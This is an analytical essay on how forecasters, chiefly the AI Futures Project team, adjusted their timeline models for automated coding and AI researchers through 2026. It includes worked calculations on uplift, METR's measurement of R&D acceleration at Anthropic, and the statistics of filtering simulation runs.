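The triangular distributions help explain that confidence. They give no probability to values outside the range and little to values near its ends. If each peak is in the middle of its range, 1/v exceeds 3.6 in 10% of draws and β exceeds 0.9 in 4%. Kwa thought only high values of both would put the date after 2036. With independent draws, both exceed those levels only 0.4% of the time. If the two were perfectly correlated, because AI research was harder than it looked in every respect, the figure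 would be 4%. The model also has no term for the wall Kwa mentions, so its probabilities apply only if there is none.

Kwa ruled out testing the model on earlier years, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. But he thought measurements of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work, could soon exclude the latest dates. Suppose AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, which means an uplift of 1.6. If that share keeps following the S-shaped curve, it reaches 95% after another 3.9 years of progress at the 2025 pace. Kwa estimated that the time horizon would then be 14 years, well short of Lifland's 125, and that a date as late as 2049 would look unlikely.

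The 1.6 came from the AI Futures website, and the team replied that it was out of date and should have been 1.8. With 1.8, the same calculation gives 2.7 years of progress and a horizon of about one year. This correction cuts the required horizon more than twelvefold but moves the date by only a little over a year, which supports Kwa's view that uplift is the better guide. But nobody had measured uplift well at either date, and the AI Futures developer doubted that it would give much tighter ranges until better data arrived. By August 2026, the forecasters had switched to coding uplift as their preferred way of setting the requirement for the Automated Coder. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the disagreement over superexponential growth as one reason.

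## How forecasters adjust for what their models omit, December 2025–October 2026

No timeline model includes every step, so forecasters often publish both a model's output and an all-things-considered forecast. The output is the range of dates that follows from the model's equations and inputs. The all-things-considered forecast is the forecaster's final judgement, after adjusting the output for whatever the model omits or may get wrong. The two are easy to confuse, and Epoch AI warned users of its Direct Approach model not to read the results as its authors' all-things-considered views.

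Forecasters rarely use a formula to adjust for what their models omit. In December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo each ran the AI Futures Model with their own inputs, considered what it might be missing, and adjusted for that in different ways.

### Adding time or widening the range

With Lifland's inputs, the model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030 and its 90th percentile was 2062. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085. AI Futures Project gives two main reasons. The first was unknown limitations and mistakes in the model. The second was that the model assumes progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would make the dates a bit later, at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data (training material generated by AI).

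Counting from December 2025, Lifland's adjustment made the median wait about a third longer and the wait to the 90th percentile nearly two-thirds longer. A missing stage of fixed length would have delayed both by the same number of years. The adjustment looks more like the effect of a missing requirement, which adds the most time in simulations where growth is slow. It also makes sense to trust the model less at long range. The forecasters' rule of thumb is that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has, and METR's time-horizon data began in 2019. By that rule, the trend should last until about 2032, three decades before the 90th percentile that Lifland was correcting.

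He had made a similar correction in April 2025, when he put the Superhuman Coder in 2030 although his model gave December 2028. By December he thought 2030 was closer to the truth, but no Superhuman Coder had arrived yet, so he was checking his old judgement against a newer model. He wanted to add less time for unknown mistakes to the new model's forecast because that model had been tested more.

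For the period after the Automated Coder, Lifland adjusted in the other direction, raising the chance of superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30% and within three years from 43% to 60%. He named omissions that would speed up progress, including the automation of chip research and production and a shift by companies towards research that needs less computing power. He still expected unknown mistakes to mean slower progress on balance, but he thought the named omissions mattered more.

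Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides, giving a 9% chance of a dramatic acceleration by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He put more weight on later dates out of caution, and more on earlier dates because of some private information and his feeling, after watching the previous five years, that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away. He mostly deferred to the model over that feeling.

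His choice has the same effect as mixing the model's distribution with a wider one that has the same median. It assumes that correcting an unknown error is as likely to move the forecast earlier as later, while Lifland's choice assumes that a later date is more likely. Past corrections don't show which assumption is right, because those to Cotra's and Davidson's models moved the dates earlier, while those to the AI 2027 timelines model moved them later.

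### The April 2026 update

Within four months, Lifland had shortened his forecast by about as much as he had lengthened it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also shifted earlier by about a year and a half.

Most of the reasons concerned time horizons. METR had published updated measurements showing a faster trend, and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast growth that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

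A simplified calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters. Suppose the current horizon is one hour, a working year is 2,000 hours and the doubling time stays constant. Reaching three years then takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another six months. The faster trend therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the change. (The real forecast moved less, because in most of the forecasters' simulations later doublings are easier.)

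The forecasters also gave some weight to evidence outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies were still predicting automated research sooner than the forecasters did, and had not abandoned those predictions as the date approached. The forecasters counted the researchers' view as slight evidence for an Automated Coder by 2029, because they would have had good reason to doubt it if no one at the companies expected it.

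Kokotajlo based his new requirement on a judgement about one impressive AI model, then used it as an input to the forecast, so the forecasting model's output is partly intuition too. A forecaster who makes an input more demanding to allow for unknowns, then adds time at the end for the same unknowns, counts them twice. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the host suggested that someone with other intuitions could fit the same data and have time horizons become infinite in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland thought this was unavoidable until people agree on a trend to extrapolate. As a partial safeguard, he wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be before he saw what those estimates implied for the curve.

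### One step estimated in three ways

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* used three methods to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires, which is the most disputed part of the model. The methods were based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Each forecaster weighted the methods, and the model combined the results.

Kokotajlo had wanted to use coding uplift (how much AI speeds up a leading company's programmers) in December but lacked a reliable series of measurements. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1. Let u be today's uplift, U the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and d the number of months in which the gain doubles. If d stays constant, the wait in months is

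$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Value | Wait in months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21 | May 2028 |
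| Current uplift | 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Current uplift | 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift | 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |
| Uplift at the target | 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift at the target | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The values for current uplift come from estimates that disagree. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 had a geometric mean of 4. Small differences between low values matter because the formula uses the gain above 1. Raising the uplift from 1.04 to 1.2 multiplies the gain by five and brings the date forward by almost a year.

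The doubling time is based mainly on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain, meaning uplift minus 1, grew twelvefold, so it doubled about every two months. But the company's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Employees probably exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they always report three times the true gain, the doubling time is still correct, but a reported uplift of 4 means a true uplift of 2. If the exaggeration is increasing, growth is slower than it appears.

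The target uplift affects the forecast date least. The full model implies an uplift of about 32 when the Automated Coder arrives, but Kokotajlo used 20 because companies can also give AI coding work that it does less efficiently than people. Raising the target from 10 to 32 delays the date by only nine months. This low sensitivity is the main advantage of using uplift over time horizons, for which both the requirement and the shape of the curve are in dispute.

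Changing the inputs together widens the range further. The wait is about nine months with an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, and five and a half years with an uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of ten months. The uplift method thus replaces much of the argument about definitions with a measurement problem, and the measurement is getting harder. The host of AXRP, who worked at METR at the time, said that METR had trouble running such studies because few people wanted to stop using AI.

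For the revenue method, the forecasters fitted an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and AI was gaining about 15 points a year. They expected revenue growth to slow soon and used a current rate of 5- to 7-fold a year. If revenue grows sixfold a year, underestimating the required revenue tenfold makes the forecast date 15 months too early. Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely tied to coding ability, since it also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

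#### What the agreement is worth

All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck by this, because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and he became somewhat more confident. (Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's answer before choosing his own uplift inputs.)

The agreement is evidence against a large error in only one method, such as a badly wrong time-horizon requirement. The evidence would be stronger if the methods were independent, but one person guessed the inputs to all three, the measurements come from the same boom, and all three use the same projections of computing power and staff. If each estimate has a standard deviation of a year, the average of the three has a standard deviation of 7 months when their errors are independent and almost 11 months when the errors have a correlation of 0.7.

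The forecasters draw from a weighted mixture, as Cotra did with her anchors, rather than averaging the dates, so any narrowing of the range is the forecaster's own decision. Three estimates of one step also can't reveal that the model is missing a different step.

### Three forecasts from one model

Brendan Halstead, the August update's third author, published a forecast for the first time. The table gives all three all-things-considered forecasts for the Automated Coder. The forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so their ranges no longer have to allow for governments slowing AI down. The forecasters had not previously been clear about this assumption.

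| August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The earliest plausible dates are within five months of each other, the medians about two years apart, and the 90th percentiles 40 years apart. Kokotajlo barely adjusted his model's output. Lifland again added time for unknown mistakes and for data.

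Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he cut the probabilities it gave him for an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. The formula for a possibly flawed argument produces the same revised figures if the model has an 80% chance of being sound and the chances otherwise are 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Halstead did not calculate them this way, but someone who thinks those fallback chances are too low would make a smaller cut.

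He also thought AI's reliability and judgement might improve more slowly than its technical skill and begin to limit uplift. On the other hand, the model's investment projections dated from December, and he had since come to expect more spending.

Halstead turned his doubts into simulation rules for the time from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, each run drew a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum. To allow for unknown stages that must happen in sequence, he gave each run a 25% chance of taking at least six months. He suspected such stages because the team had only just added the time needed to retrain a model after its algorithms improve. Nobody has measured the 25%, but a reader can see which omission it stands for and change it, which is harder to do with a median that someone has moved by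 eighteen months.

### How fast events have moved

The case for adding time would be stronger if earlier forecasts had usually been too early. The forecasters' own scenario, AI 2027, provides one test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and expressed each result as a pace, where 100% means on schedule. In February they estimated the overall pace at about 65%. More data raised the estimate to about 75% in July. The August estimates ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were combined.

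The individual results varied a great deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late.
- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, and at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve that the team had published on a graph.
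- Research uplift was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of what it was at the start.

The scenario has coding fully automated about 21 months after publication. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, full automation comes in December 2027. At 75% it comes in August 2027, and at 60% in March 2028. The method of averaging matters as much as the data. In February, averages over categories of prediction gave a pace as low as 58%, which puts the date in April 2028, while the median over individual predictions was 84%, which puts it in May 2027.

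The calculation assumes that the pace stays the same. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for that moved the start of the scenario's takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028. Unlike a list of omissions, grading accounts for any omitted obstacle that has already been slowing AI down, even if nobody has identified it, because the measured pace includes its effect. Obstacles that lie further ahead are not yet reflected in the data.

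*AI 2027* forecast somewhat faster progress than occurred, but most other forecasts were too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts from several groups, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. Progress they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

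| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
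| AI solves a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He attributes this to two mistakes. First, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. Second, he thought about test scores in the wrong units. On an exponential curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a score can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly. After he corrected both mistakes in late 2025, his forecasts became more accurate.

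### What a shared run of errors can support

At first sight Todd's comparison is an argument against adding time, and perhaps for subtracting it. But the misses are not separate pieces of evidence. Nearly all of them have the same cause, which is that AI as a whole improved faster after 2024 than people expected. If n forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, they tell an observer as much about the forecasters' general bias as

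$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts would. With a correlation of 0.8, ten forecasts are worth 1.2 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth no more than 1.25. Todd's table is therefore strong evidence that one period surprised people, and weak evidence that forecasters will underestimate the next one.

Other records show errors in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals with short timelines. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on METR's research tasks. The medians were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 81%). The forecasters expected AI companies' revenue to be about half the actual figure, and public concern about technology to be about three times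 the actual level. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Older evidence is mixed too. Open Philanthropy analyzed a forecasting tournament and found that entrants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computation and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored an earlier survey of 352 AI experts on 32 milestones and judged their forecasts about right overall.

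A good record in one area also may not carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that Kokotajlo's technical predictions have held up much better than his political and cultural ones. *AI 2027*, for example, had China merging its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, but they still compete. Political misjudgments matter little for a forecast that assumes development at full speed, but much more for a forecast of when an Automated Coder will actually exist, since governments and companies may decide to slow down.

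Forecasters also risk correcting for the same error twice. Most of the people Todd scored had misjudged the rate of progress, and the AI Futures forecasters had already moved to a faster rate in April. If they now took another year off their forecasts because forecasters tend to underestimate AI, they would count the fast trend twice. The misses are even weaker evidence about steps that a model lacks. A test can show that AI writes better code than anyone expected, but not whether good code is enough to replace a company's programmers. Lifland's extra time is supposed to cover that kind of gap.

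The case for widening a forecast is therefore stronger than the case for moving its median in either direction. Moving the median requires a specific reason, such as a data shortage, that later evidence can confirm or rule out. One precedent supports Lifland's general allowance for mistakes. The known bugs in the 2025 model mostly made its dates too early, but the newer model may not have bugs of that kind. His two forecasts from April 2025 will eventually provide a clearer test of his adjustment. If the Superhuman Coder arrives before about the middle of 2029, the model's date of December 2028 will have been closer than his adjusted date of 2030.

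## Evidence to which the model had given less than 4%, November 2026

Besides dates, every simulated run of the AI Futures Model includes a figure for how much AI is speeding up progress at each point. Researchers can test that figure against measurements long before any milestone arrives. Kokotajlo had hoped for such a test since the model's release. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, he said he was eager for good real-world data on the speed-up before full automation, so that he could compare it with the model's prediction.

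The most detailed data yet appeared on 5 November 2026, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### What METR measured

For eleven weeks ending on 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists their evidence as about 15 interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

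METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
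| Alternative analyses of AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

Some choices of analysis leave almost no acceleration, so the choice matters more at the low end than the confidence interval suggests. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case including the rivals could hide a real acceleration.

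Much also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. The internal models rule that out, but they are consistent with a jump combined with faster growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matches the data well. Forecasts depend on how much of the progress came from the jump, because a one-time jump does not repeat.

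Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. To avoid helping other developers, it removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter, but outsiders have to take most of METR's case on trust.

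Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

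### From a doubled pace to 1.7

AI may not have caused all of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these figures into a speed-up due to AI of 1.7. Taking 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same number:

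$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more in November 2026. On this measure, the world was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February, research uplift was one of the measures behind schedule.

The size of the surprise depends on both the pace and AI's share of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.4, the all-developer figure, instead of 2, the same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.3. dprkay's figure of 1.63 gives 1.5, as does a doubled pace if AI accounts for only 60% of the acceleration instead of 80%. The 80% is harder to check because METR's reasons for it are redacted.

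Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, also underestimated the speed-up in 2026, expecting only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz.

### How much faster the researchers must be

A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, which Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

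Her first step is to separate algorithms from training computation. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. Let k be the overall pace relative to the old one, and w the share of the old growth that came from better algorithms. The pace of algorithmic progress then rises by a factor of

$$m = 1 + \frac{k-1}{w}$$

Cotra estimates that algorithmic gains must come about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, which corresponds to a w of two-thirds to one-half. She widens the range to 2 to 3 times because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

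Algorithmic progress requires both labour and computation to test ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. Progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so multiplying progress by m requires m² times as much effective labour, or 4 to 9 times as much.

Squaring doubles the width of a range on a logarithmic scale, so the top of Cotra's range for algorithmic gains is 1.5 times the bottom, while the top of her range for labour is 2.25 times the bottom. The table repeats the calculation with METR's outer values, using both values of w. Its last column counts only 80% of the acceleration, on a logarithmic scale, as due to AI.

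| Overall pace | Algorithmic gains | Labour, if AI causes all of it | Labour, if AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times | 1.8 to 2.2 times |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times | 4.5 to 6.2 times |
| 3 | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times | 9.7 to 15 times |

METR's lowest and highest values differ by a factor of 2.3, but the implied labour in the third column ranges from 2.1 to 25, a factor of 12. The low end corresponds to AI as a helpful tool, and the high end corresponds to a laboratory where AI does nearly everything.

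The square comes from a guess about the exponent on labour. In Kwa's simpler model that exponent is about 0.2, so labour would have to rise by a factor of m to the fifth power. Making algorithmic gains 2.5 times as fast would then require about 98 times as much labour, roughly what his model gives when AI does 99% of research tasks. If both Kwa's exponent and METR's estimate are right, either Anthropic is close to full automation or something besides AI labour is speeding up its progress.

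Cotra's last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so holding the new pace takes more and more labour. She guesses that the uplift needed today is about 10 times. A rough check with the AI Futures Model's figures supports this. If algorithmic efficiency had been growing threefold a year and then grew 2.5 times as fast for six months, it would end up 2.3 times as high as on its old path. With Lifland's median for how quickly ideas get harder, keeping up the pace would then take 1.7 times as much labour as at the start, which raises the required uplift from 6.3 times to about 10.

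#### Whether tenfold is believable

Cotra compares her estimate with reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own uplift at about 12 times. But these reports come from informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, and METR treats them as very loose evidence.

Tenfold here means everyone does everything, including thinking and meetings, ten times as fast, which is a much stronger claim than having ten times as many staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of speedup serial labour acceleration. Greenblatt thought there that even a fourfold value was very unlikely for Anthropic at the time.

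Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, tests such numbers by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. He first calculated that a sevenfold uplift would explain an overall speed-up of about 1.6. He then noticed that, in Greenblatt's model, a company with that uplift should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing frontier AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. The 98% fits a rule that doubling everyone's speed is worth quadrupling the staff. Under that rule, seven times the speed is worth 49 times the people, and 1/49 is about 2%.

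OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. At the median, they would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of their team's computing power, which implies an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12. But the researchers were comparing frontier AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the 1.3 excludes any help from GPT-5.2. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than the survey implies.

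METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a randomised pilot, gave people eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. This too compares two AI models, and the task has a clear score, which probably suits AI better than most research does. The pilot shows that a change of model can make a large difference, but it is far from confirming a tenfold speed-up.

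#### More computing power for experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out training computation as the explanation, but not computation for experiments. He thinks Anthropic has almost certainly put more computation into experiments, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them test more ideas.

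Greenblatt's model implies that doubling experimental computing power relative to trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. That is about 31% of a doubling in progress on a logarithmic scale, leaving a factor of 1.6 for AI and everything else. Tadepalli expects experiments to matter roughly as much as AI. If each further doubling has the same effect, this would require experimental computing power about three times the trend level, which is a lot but not absurd for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Without knowing how far Anthropic's experimental computing power is above trend, a forecaster can't say whether AI's contribution is nearer 1.4 or 1.7.

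### Keeping only the runs that match

Lifland and colleagues had a model that already produced both quantities of interest: the speed-up in November 2026 and the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). To bring in METR's result they kept the model and its input distributions, discarded every run that did not match the new figure, and looked at the dates in the remaining runs. If a is the speed-up in November and T the date of the milestone, then

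$$P(T \le t \mid a \approx 1.7) \approx \frac{\text{number of runs with } a \approx 1.7 \text{ and } T \le t}{\text{number of runs with } a \approx 1.7}$$

Conditioning keeps only the runs whose inputs combined to give the observed value, so it updates every input at once, including those nobody measured. In the median surviving run, for example, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026.

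The filtered model's median date for SAR was February 2027, three months after the update. Lifland and colleagues then also required that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. This made the dates later, because a rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is slower than the growth in most runs that matched only the November figure.

They also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for SAR |
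|---|---|
| Model filtered on 1.7 in November | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can drive a runaway acceleration | During 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

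The taste method gives two dates, only one of which includes uncertainty about the parameters. The index method gives December if the self-reported uplift is accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier. The extrapolations of taste, self-reported uplift and automated tasks all leave out any further speed-up from automation, which should make their dates too late. The self-reported uplift may be too high, which would make the mid-2028 date too early.

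In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for SAR was the end of 2028. By November, all the forecasters thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they saw a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to match top experts at nearly everything would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warned that small differences in acceleration can lead to very large differences in dates.

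### What a few surviving runs can support

If less than 4% of runs have a speed-up of at least 1.7, then fewer than 400 runs in 10,000 do, and fewer still are close to 1.7. If only 25 runs remain, an estimated 50% chance has a standard error of 10 percentage points. More runs would reduce this random error, but the estimate would still depend on the tails of the input distributions.

In an invented example of the problem, the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. The gain is 0.7 in November, and the milestone arrives when it reaches 10. Each row of the table matches the November figure exactly.

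| Gain in May 2026 | Doubling time | Months from November to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6 months | 6 |
| 0.10 | 2.1 months | 8 |
| 0.20 | 3.3 months | 13 |
| 0.35 | 6 months | 23 |

A low start with fast growth and a high start with slow growth can both produce the November figure, so the forecaster's original distributions determine how many of the survivors are of each kind. Suppose those distributions gave the second and fourth rows a 0.2% chance each and the other rows almost no chance. After filtering, the chance of reaching the milestone within a year would be 50%. That chance would be 75% if the second row had started with 0.6%, and 20% if the second row had started with 0.05%.

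In August, nobody could have justified choosing 0.6% over 0.05%, or needed to, because the choice hardly affected the forecast. People set input distributions by thinking about central values and perhaps an 80% interval. The shape beyond that usually comes from whatever formula they chose. Filtering on a surprising result discards the range the forecaster thought about, leaving only the tail that came from the formula.

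If the second observation, the gain in May, was 0.2, only the third row fits, and the wait is 13 months. The May condition is therefore worth including even though it leaves fewer runs. But the May value of 1.2 is itself an estimate, and a true value of 1.35 would put the milestone ten months later.

Filtering on 1.7 also treats the measurement as exact. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to a speed-up of 1.2, 26% to 1.4 and 4% to 1.7, and the estimate has a typical error of about 28%, which would make METR's 1.3 to 3 roughly a 90% range around 2. An estimate of 1.7 would then change the three chances to 53%, 39% and 8%, so a forecaster who fully trusted the model would conclude that the measurement was probably too high. Keeping only the runs at 1.7 means trusting the measurement completely for the speed-up and still trusting the model for everything else.

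### Where the model may have gone wrong

The filtered forecast assumes that the model is sound and that the world is following one of its less likely paths. But a result this unlikely is also evidence against the model. Suppose a reader was 80% confident in the model in August, and thought a speed-up this large had a 20% chance of happening if the model was flawed. The reader's confidence should now fall to about 44%, because the result was five times as likely if the model was flawed as if it was sound.

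Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in both the model's parameter values and its structure. They describe the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates is the estimate of how much AI helps with coding when it is nearly good enough to be an Automated Coder. This part of the model changed most in December 2025, when the forecasters lowered the estimate because it was too high. They were right to lower it, but the new estimate now looks too low.

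Their results also suggest that the link between ability and usefulness may be steeper than the model allows, because uplift must recently have grown by a larger factor with each point on the capability index. In the surviving runs, the speed-up instead comes largely from research taste.

The forecast date for SAR depends on which explanation is right. In the model, even unlimited coding speeds up research only by a fixed factor, so a large early gain from coding is weak evidence of how soon AI will match the best researchers at choosing experiments. A gain from taste is much stronger evidence, because taste is what separates the Automated Coder from SAR. If extra coding help or computing power produced the November figure, filtering would attribute part of it to taste and make the forecast date for SAR too early. *TasteVal*'s method could test this by checking whether AI's taste in September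 matched that of a median researcher.

### Why agreement in August had not helped

In August the forecasters' three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* opens by reporting that the forecasters felt "somewhat more confident". In November they had to revise their forecasts sharply.

The three methods differed only in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. They shared every later step, including the equations that convert AI's ability into faster research. METR's result concerned those shared steps. If the equations underestimated how much AI speeds up research before full automation, all three dates would have been too late.

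Let each method's date contain an error c that it shares with the others and an error e of its own. The differences between the dates depend only on e, because c cancels when one date is subtracted from another. The variance of the average of three dates is

$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{3}$$

Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 18 months and each method's own error has one of 6 months. The three dates will then usually fall within about 10 months of each other, but the error in their average will have a standard deviation of just over 18 months. Adding more methods of setting the same number would barely reduce that error. The agreement between the methods did provide some evidence that the required effective compute was not wildly wrong, and METR's result does not contradict that.

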